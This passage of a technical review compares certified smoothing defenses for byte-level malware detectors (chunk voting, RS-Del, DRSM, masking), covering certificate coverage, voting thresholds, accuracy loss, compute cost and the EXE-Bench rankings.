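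Chunk voting and RS-Del each cover files that the other does not, so the number of files covered doesn't help in choosing between them. Chunk voting's certificate for a single fixed patch position covers more than 10^287,000 files, while RS-Del's covers fewer than 10^1,200. But RS-Del's certificate includes every file with one inserted byte, and chunk voting's excludes most of them.

### Both limits depend on the voting threshold

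If a malware verdict requires only 5% of the votes, the maximum number of edits RS-Del can certify against for malware rises from 138 to 597, well above the chunk-voting detector's 234 scattered bytes.

A chunk-voting detector could also lower its threshold. At 5%, 30 of the program's 586 chunks would be enough for a malware verdict. If the other votes stayed the same, the attacker could change 497 of the 527 malicious chunks, or instead append about 5 MB of benign content, without altering the label. The lower threshold would therefore greatly reduce the scheme's weakness to payloads as large as the file.

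As with RS-Del, keeping false alarms low would require a stricter base classifier, which would produce fewer malicious votes on real malware. Gibert and colleagues did not test this, so the figure of 497 is optimistic.

Ponte and colleagues kept the smoothing defenses at a majority vote in their benchmark because retuning them might interfere with certification. But neither proof requires a majority. RS-Del's formula includes the threshold, and the chunk count works for any threshold if the certificate uses the same one. The defender can also safely change the base classifier's cutoff if they recompute the votes and certificates afterward.

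### Which changes should a certificate cover?

Huang and colleagues object that DRSM's model of a single contiguous patch "can be readily broken by many published attacks", citing Disp and the slack-space attack. Saha and colleagues' own classification partly supports the objection, since in their 2023 preprint they classed only four of the nine attacks they tested as fitting fully within the model.

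The objection is correct that a proof about one patch does not apply to most of these attacks, but this does not mean that the attacks fool the detector. Disp got only 1% of the malware samples past DRSM-24.

The objection is also weaker against a detector with hundreds of small chunks, whose certificate covers overwritten bytes in several places. The slack attack had a median edit distance of 34.7 KB on Sleipnir2. In one stretch, those bytes would touch about 70 chunks, far fewer than the 234 that the example program can lose. A few separate stretches would add only a few more. Whether the certificate covers Disp depends on how many chunks the moved code came from. The objection still applies fully to insertions that shift old content off the chunk boundaries.

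Gibert and colleagues object in turn that a radius of 128 bytes is "insufficient to cover the attack space" of current attacks, which usually change thousands of bytes. Huang and colleagues largely concede this. They say 128 bytes is orders of magnitude below the median size of several published attacks, and call certification against thousands or millions of changed bytes an open challenge.

One argument for edit distance is that it roughly measures the attacker's effort, because many attacks make small changes one after another and the distance grows with the number of steps. This is reasonable for attacks that rewrite instructions or adjust header fields, but not for attacks that append content, because copying 100,000 bytes from a benign program is hardly more work than copying 100.

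The size objection therefore holds for RS-Del, whose guarantee is too small for some of the easiest attacks, but chunk voting's guarantee can also be too small. GAMMA's median edit distance on Sleipnir2 was 2.10 MB, seven times the length of the example program, and neither certificate covers a payload of that size.

Gibert and colleagues also argue that random noise is a poor match for malware because attackers have to put their payloads in specific places to keep the program working. This argument fits appended bytes, slack space and new sections well, but not attacks that rewrite code throughout the file. They name Disp among the attacks that can get past RS-Del, but they did not test chunk voting against it.

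Later comparisons have not settled which changes to a file matter most. Giri and colleagues list DRSM as a defense against contiguous changes and the 2023 version of chunk voting as a defense against patch and append attacks. These descriptions match the published theorems but omit changes to scattered bytes.

Ponte and colleagues measure attack size by edit distance because attacks both insert and replace bytes. On that scale, chunk voting has a certified radius of zero for the example program, since one badly placed insertion can void its guarantee. RS-Del's 138 edits would cover about 0.01% of a scale that runs to 1 MB. Both guarantees therefore look negligible on this scale, even though they are very different.

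A defender could run both detectors and label a file malicious if either one does. If both certify the original as malware, the combined verdict survives any change that at least one certificate covers. The combination would also produce every false alarm that either detector produces, and a benign verdict would be guaranteed only for changes that both certificates cover. The combined guarantee would still not cover some simple attacks, such as inserting one byte near the front of the file and appending 10,000 at the end.

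## Clean accuracy lost and computation added

A smoothed detector usually mislabels more unmodified files than the network it is built on, and it may have to label hundreds of copies of each file. The size of both effects depends heavily on the test files and the implementation.

### Each scheme against its own baseline

The table compares smoothed MalConv detectors with an undefended MalConv from the same study. Accuracies are in percent.

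| Scheme | Test files | Size limit | Test split | Undefended | Smoothed | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRSM-4 | PACE | first 2 MB read | 15% held out | 98.61 | 98.18 | −0.43 |
| DRSM-24 | PACE | first 2 MB read | 15% held out | 98.61 | 90.24 | −8.37 |
| Chunk voting, z = 512 | BODMAS | files over 1 MB removed | newest files | 96.96 | 96.06 | −0.90 |
| Masking, 20% | BODMAS | files over 1 MB removed | newest files | 96.96 | 98.60 | +1.64 |
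| Deletion, stated rate 3% | BODMAS | files over 1 MB removed | newest files | 96.96 | 98.09 | +1.13 |
| RS-Del, 99.5% | Sleipnir2 | first 2 MB read | random 20% | 98.9 | 96.5 | −2.4 |
| RS-Del, 97% | VTFeed | first 2 MB read | random 10% | 98.9 | 92.1 | −6.8 |
| RS-Del, 99% | VTFeed | first 2 MB read | random 10% | 98.9 | 86.9 | −12.0 |

Rows from different datasets cannot be ranked against each other. At a 99% deletion rate, RS-Del lost 0.8 points of clean accuracy on Sleipnir2 and 12 on VTFeed, so the dataset alone changed the loss by a factor of 15.

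Huang and colleagues measured accuracy at a fixed false alarm rate, but Saha and colleagues and Gibert and colleagues did not, so the accuracy lost on PACE and BODMAS could come from missed malware, false alarms, or both.

Small differences in clean accuracy are unreliable even when the data are the same. Two masking experiments, from 2023 and 2024, used the same selection of BODMAS programs. In the 2023 experiment, undefended MalConv scored 98.03% and the masked version 97.61%. In the 2024 experiment, the undefended network scored 96.96% and the masked one 98.60%. A change of a percentage point or so can therefore come from differences in training rather than from the defense.

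The table has no row for masking at a rate high enough to certify anything. Huang and colleagues plot RS-Abn's certified accuracy but do not list its clean accuracy.

### Clean accuracy on BODMAS

Gibert and colleagues tested each defense with three networks, and they tested chunk voting with four chunk sizes. Each cell shows test accuracy, with validation accuracy in brackets.

| Version | MalConv | MalConvGCT | AvastConv |
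|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.96 (96.80) | 96.71 (95.71) | 98.69 (98.43) |
| Masking | 98.60 (98.77) | 99.17 (98.22) | 98.36 (98.40) |
| Deletion | 98.09 (98.17) | 99.36 (99.00) | 98.65 (98.53) |
| Chunk voting, z = 512 | 96.06 (94.36) | 95.75 (94.18) | 96.24 (86.89) |
| Chunk voting, z = 1,024 | 92.90 (91.71) | 96.46 (94.27) | 96.05 (87.08) |
| Chunk voting, z = 2,048 | 95.64 (93.63) | 96.29 (94.28) | 95.85 (87.08) |
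| Chunk voting, z = 4,096 | 96.23 (94.36) | 93.26 (93.84) | 95.10 (86.54) |

Chunk voting reduced accuracy in all twelve cases, by 0.25 to 4.06 points on the test set and 2.0 on average. The loss did not vary regularly with chunk size. MalConv did worst with 1,024-byte chunks, the size at which MalConvGCT did best.

Masking and deletion raised the accuracy of MalConv and MalConvGCT by 1.1 to 2.7 points and slightly lowered AvastConv's.

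Masking at 20% certifies nothing, and neither does deletion at 3%, the rate probably used here, so these gains do not mean that a detector can be certified without losing accuracy. At these rates, smoothing works more like mild data augmentation, which often helps a network generalize.

Someone choosing a detector by validation accuracy would have rejected AvastConv with chunk voting, which did better on the test set. It scored about 87% on the validation set and 95 to 96% on the test set, although the test programs are newer and further from the training data. At z = 512, its accuracy was 11.5 points below the undefended version's on the validation set and 2.5 points below on the test set.

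Gibert and colleagues also report the area under the ROC curve, which normally measures how well a detector's scores separate malware from benign files across all thresholds. Their values are all within 0.2 points of plain accuracy, probably because they computed the area from the final labels instead of the scores. If so, it adds almost no information.

### Bytes processed per file

A simple way to estimate computing cost is to count the bytes that the base classifier has to process. An undefended network reads a file of L bytes once. Chunk voting also reads it once, in pieces, plus a little padding. Masking keeps every copy at full length, so n copies require nL bytes. Deletion shortens each copy, which reduces the total to

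n · (1 − p_del) · L.

The table gives the added computation in passes, where one pass means reading the whole file once. Huang and colleagues use 1,000 copies of the file to choose a label and another 4,000 to certify it.

| Scheme | Passes for a label | Passes for a label and certificate | Bytes for a label, 300,000-byte program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 1 | – | 300,000 |
| Chunk voting, z = 512 | 1 | 1 | 300,032 |
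| Masking | 1,000 | 5,000 | 300 million |
| RS-Del, 97% | 30 | 150 | 9 million |
| RS-Del, 99% | 10 | 50 | 3 million |
| RS-Del, 99.5% | 5 | 25 | 1.5 million |

Chunk voting's certificate needs no further passes because the vote count that decides the label also determines the margin. For RS-Del, a higher deletion rate reduces the base classifier's computation and raises the maximum radius. Only accuracy limits how high the defender can set the rate.

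DRSM makes one pass over its 2 MB input but may need more memory than MalConv, which has about 1.07 million parameters. If each chunk position has its own network, as the published code suggests, DRSM-24 stores about 26 million parameters.

### Making the copies takes longer than labeling them

The byte count doesn't include the work of producing the copies. Huang and colleagues timed both steps for 1,000 copies of a 1 MB file on a desktop computer. They made the copies on an AMD Ryzen 7 5800X processor and ran MalConv on an NVIDIA RTX 3090 graphics card.

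| Scheme | Making the copies | Running MalConv |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, 90% | 10.42 s | 0.070 s |
| Deletion, 99% | 8.79 s | 0.043 s |
| Masking, 90% | 15.29 s | 0.352 s |
| Masking, 99% | 15.60 s | 0.352 s |

At a deletion rate of 99%, making the copies took 99.5% of the running time. MalConv ran about eight times faster on these copies than on masked ones, although counting passes suggests it should run 100 times faster. The whole procedure was 1.8 times faster.

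Much of this computation comes from the implementation. Deciding separately whether to keep each byte takes about a billion random decisions for 1,000 copies of a 1 MB file, whatever the deletion rate. A program could instead draw the distance to the next surviving byte from a geometric distribution, which gives the copies the same distribution and leaves the certificate unchanged. At a 99% deletion rate, this would take about ten million draws. Huang and colleagues suggest making the copies in parallel or on the graphics card.

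Certifying a whole test set was slow. On Sleipnir2's 13,904 test files, with a deletion or masking rate of 95%, RS-Del took 65 hours (about 17 seconds per file), the version that deletes whole instructions took 140 hours (36 seconds), and RS-Abn took 210 hours (54 seconds). Undefended MalConv labeled the same files in five minutes. These runs used NVIDIA P100 cards with 12 cores of an Intel Xeon Gold 6326. On VTFeed, certification at a 97% deletion rate took 500 hours, or about 65 seconds per file, on an RTX 3090 and six cores of an AMD Threadripper PRO 3975WX.

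### Labeling time without a graphics card

Detectors on ordinary office computers often have to run without a graphics card. Gibert and colleagues timed MalConv without one on an Intel i7-7700K, and Ponte and colleagues did the same on a newer Intel i9-14900KF. Ponte and colleagues report a speed score of e^(−t), where t is the average time per file in seconds, and the last column converts the score back to seconds.

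| MalConv version | i7-7700K, seconds per file | i9-14900KF, seconds per file |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.013 | 0.02 |
| Chunk voting | 0.054 | 0.01 |
| Masking, 20 copies | 0.288 | – |
| Masking, 100 copies | 1.554 | 2.4 |
| Deletion, 20 copies | 0.274 | – |
| Deletion, 100 copies | 1.424 | 1.7 |

Chunk voting took four times as long as the undefended network in one of the two studies and no longer in the other. A likely reason is the difference in chunk size. Gibert and colleagues used 512-byte chunks, whereas Ponte and colleagues give 32,768 bytes as an example chunk size. A 300,000-byte program splits into 586 of the smaller chunks or ten of the larger, and each chunk adds some fixed overhead. Small chunks give short files larger certificates, but they take more time than the byte count suggests.

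The slowdown also depends on the network. On the i7-7700K, chunk voting took about ten times as long as undefended MalConvGCT and twelve times as long as undefended AvastConv.

Based on the i9-14900KF times, undefended MalConv would take about half an hour to scan 100,000 files. Deletion with 100 copies would take 46 hours, and masking would take 67 hours. At the same pace, a deletion certificate from 4,000 copies would take about 66 seconds per file, but a defender doesn't need to certify every file scanned, because certifying a test set once is enough to measure certified accuracy.

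Giri and colleagues smoothed EMBER features instead of raw bytes, which they considered "way too computationally heavy". Their detector extracts 2,381 numbers from a file once and makes 50 altered copies of those numbers, which is far less work than copying the file 50 times.

### Training time

Smoothing can make training slower or faster. On a P100 card with four processor cores, Huang and colleagues trained an undefended MalConv for 50 passes through Sleipnir2 in 22 hours, but it had converged after 15 passes. RS-Del took 39 hours for 100 passes and converged after 50, and RS-Abn took 40 hours for 100 passes and converged after 90. Training to convergence therefore took roughly 7 hours for the undefended network, 20 for deletion (RS-Del) and 36 for masking (RS-Abn).

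On their desktop computer, one pass through the training files took about five times as long with masking as with deletion. On the P100, the two methods took almost the same time, possibly because the four cores that prepared the training copies were the bottleneck.

In Ponte and colleagues' experiments on an RTX 4090, deletion made training much faster. MalConv took 19.5 hours to train undefended, 2.9 with deletion, 2.1 with fixed-size chunks and 146.5 with masking. They stopped each run once its validation loss no longer improved, so the times depend on how soon that happened and how long each pass took.

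### Thirty detectors trained on the same files

*EXE-Bench* offers the best comparison on equal terms. Ponte and colleagues trained 30 detectors on the same 80% of their EMBER files and scored each on four measures from 0 to 1:

- F1 on a random 10% of the EMBER files;
- F1 on programs dated 2019 to 2022, averaged over ten periods and weighted by the number of files in each;
- the detection rate under attack, averaged over attack sizes;
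- the speed score.

The overall score is the mean of the four. Besides MalConv and AvastConv, the networks include BBDnn, which reads only the first 100 KB of a file, and NGramConv, which has a single layer of short filters. ResNet18 is an image classifier that takes the file as a grayscale image. Only one detector, a set of decision trees, uses features designed by experts.

Ponte and colleagues tested four kinds of chunk voting. "Fixed size" is Gibert and colleagues' scheme, and "fixed number" divides every file into the same number of parts, as DRSM does. "Sequential" and "random" use chunks sized as a percentage of the file.

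| Rank | Detector | Version | F1 | F1, later years | Under attack | Speed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decision trees | undefended | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 2 | BBDnn | undefended | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| 3 | BBDnn | chunks, fixed size | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 4 | BBDnn | chunks, fixed number | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| 5 | BBDnn | chunks, sequential | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
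| 6 | BBDnn | chunks, random | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 7–10 | AvastConv | chunks, fixed size | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| 7–10 | AvastConv | chunks, fixed number | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| 7–10 | MalConv | undefended | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| 7–10 | NGramConv | chunks, fixed size | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| 11 | NGramConv | undefended | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
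| 12 | MalConv | chunks, fixed number | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| 13 | NGramConv | chunks, fixed number | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 14 | MalConv | chunks, fixed size | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| 15–19 | MalConv | chunks, sequential | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| 15–19 | MalConv | chunks, random | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| 15–19 | AvastConv | chunks, random | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
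| 15–19 | AvastConv | chunks, sequential | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| 15–19 | ResNet18 | undefended | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| 20–22 | BBDnn | deletion | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| 20–22 | NGramConv | chunks, sequential | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| 20–22 | NGramConv | chunks, random | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| 23 | BBDnn | masking | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
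| 24 | MalConv | deletion | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| 25–26 | NGramConv | deletion | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| 25–26 | AvastConv | undefended | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| 27 | AvastConv | deletion | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| 28 | MalConv | masking | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| 29 | AvastConv | masking | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 30 | NGramConv | masking | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.19 |

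The choice of network matters more than the defense. Four of the six best detectors are chunk-voting versions of BBDnn, but undefended BBDnn beats all four. Every smoothed version of MalConv has a lower F1 and a lower score under attack than undefended MalConv.

AvastConv appears to gain a great deal from smoothing only because its undefended version did so badly here. On BODMAS, AvastConv was the most accurate of the three undefended networks.

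Testing on later programs reduced accuracy far more than smoothing did. MalConv's F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.52 on later programs, whereas chunk voting and deletion lowered it by 0.03 to 0.05 on the original test set. Most smoothed versions of MalConv did about as well as the undefended one on the later programs. The last period contains 43% of the dated files, so F1 on later programs mostly reflects programs from early 2022.

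Ponte and colleagues suggest that voting over fixed-size chunks holds up well over time because it gives more weight to the headers, which change less than code. This explanation is doubtful because the headers of a typical program fit in one large chunk and get only one vote. MalConv with fixed-size chunks also did worse on later programs than MalConv without chunks.

Deletion ranks low largely because of the speed score. When Ponte and colleagues left that score out, BBDnn with deletion rose from 22nd place to fourth. A company that scans files overnight on a server might reasonably prefer the ranking without speed to the published one.

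A certificate does not raise any of the benchmark's four scores. Ponte and colleagues left out certified accuracy because deletion would have needed about 4,000 copies of each file instead of 100. The benchmark therefore measures the drawbacks of smoothing but only some of its intended benefits.

### Majority votes and false alarms

Ponte and colleagues set each undefended detector's threshold to give false alarms on 1% of benign files. They used a majority vote for the smoothed detectors, whatever false alarm rate this produced, because they thought changing the output might interfere with certification. They acknowledge that this gives the smoothed detectors a slight advantage and expect the F1 score to account for it.

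F1 only partly describes a detector's errors, because detectors with very different false-positive rates can have the same score. On a test set with EMBER's mix of files, a detector that flags 1% of benign programs and misses about a tenth of the malware would have an F1 of 0.94. So would one that catches all malware but flags about 15% of benign programs, which would make it unusable on most office networks.

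The attack score has the same problem because it counts only detected malware. A detector that flagged every file would get a perfect score under attack and an F1 of about 0.70. BBDnn with masking has the third-highest score under attack, 0.62, and an F1 of 0.67, so some of its apparent robustness could come from false alarms.

Calibrating a detector can leave its certificates valid, as it did for RS-Del. Huang and colleagues adjusted the base classifier's threshold to reach a false alarm rate of 0.5% for each share of votes they required for a malware verdict.

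The same method would work for chunk voting. The defender saves the network's score for every chunk of the benign validation files, raises the per-chunk threshold until the vote flags only 1% of those files, and then fixes it. Adjusting the required share of votes instead is less precise when there are few chunks. With 12 votes, the malicious share can take only 13 values, so there may be no cutoff that gives a false alarm rate close to 1%.

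The loss in clean accuracy can be large when detectors are compared at the same false alarm rate. With that rate fixed at 0.5% on VTFeed, RS-Del at a 97% deletion rate missed about 15% of the malware, while undefended MalConv missed less than 2%. Gibert and colleagues do not report chunk voting's miss rate at a fixed false alarm rate.
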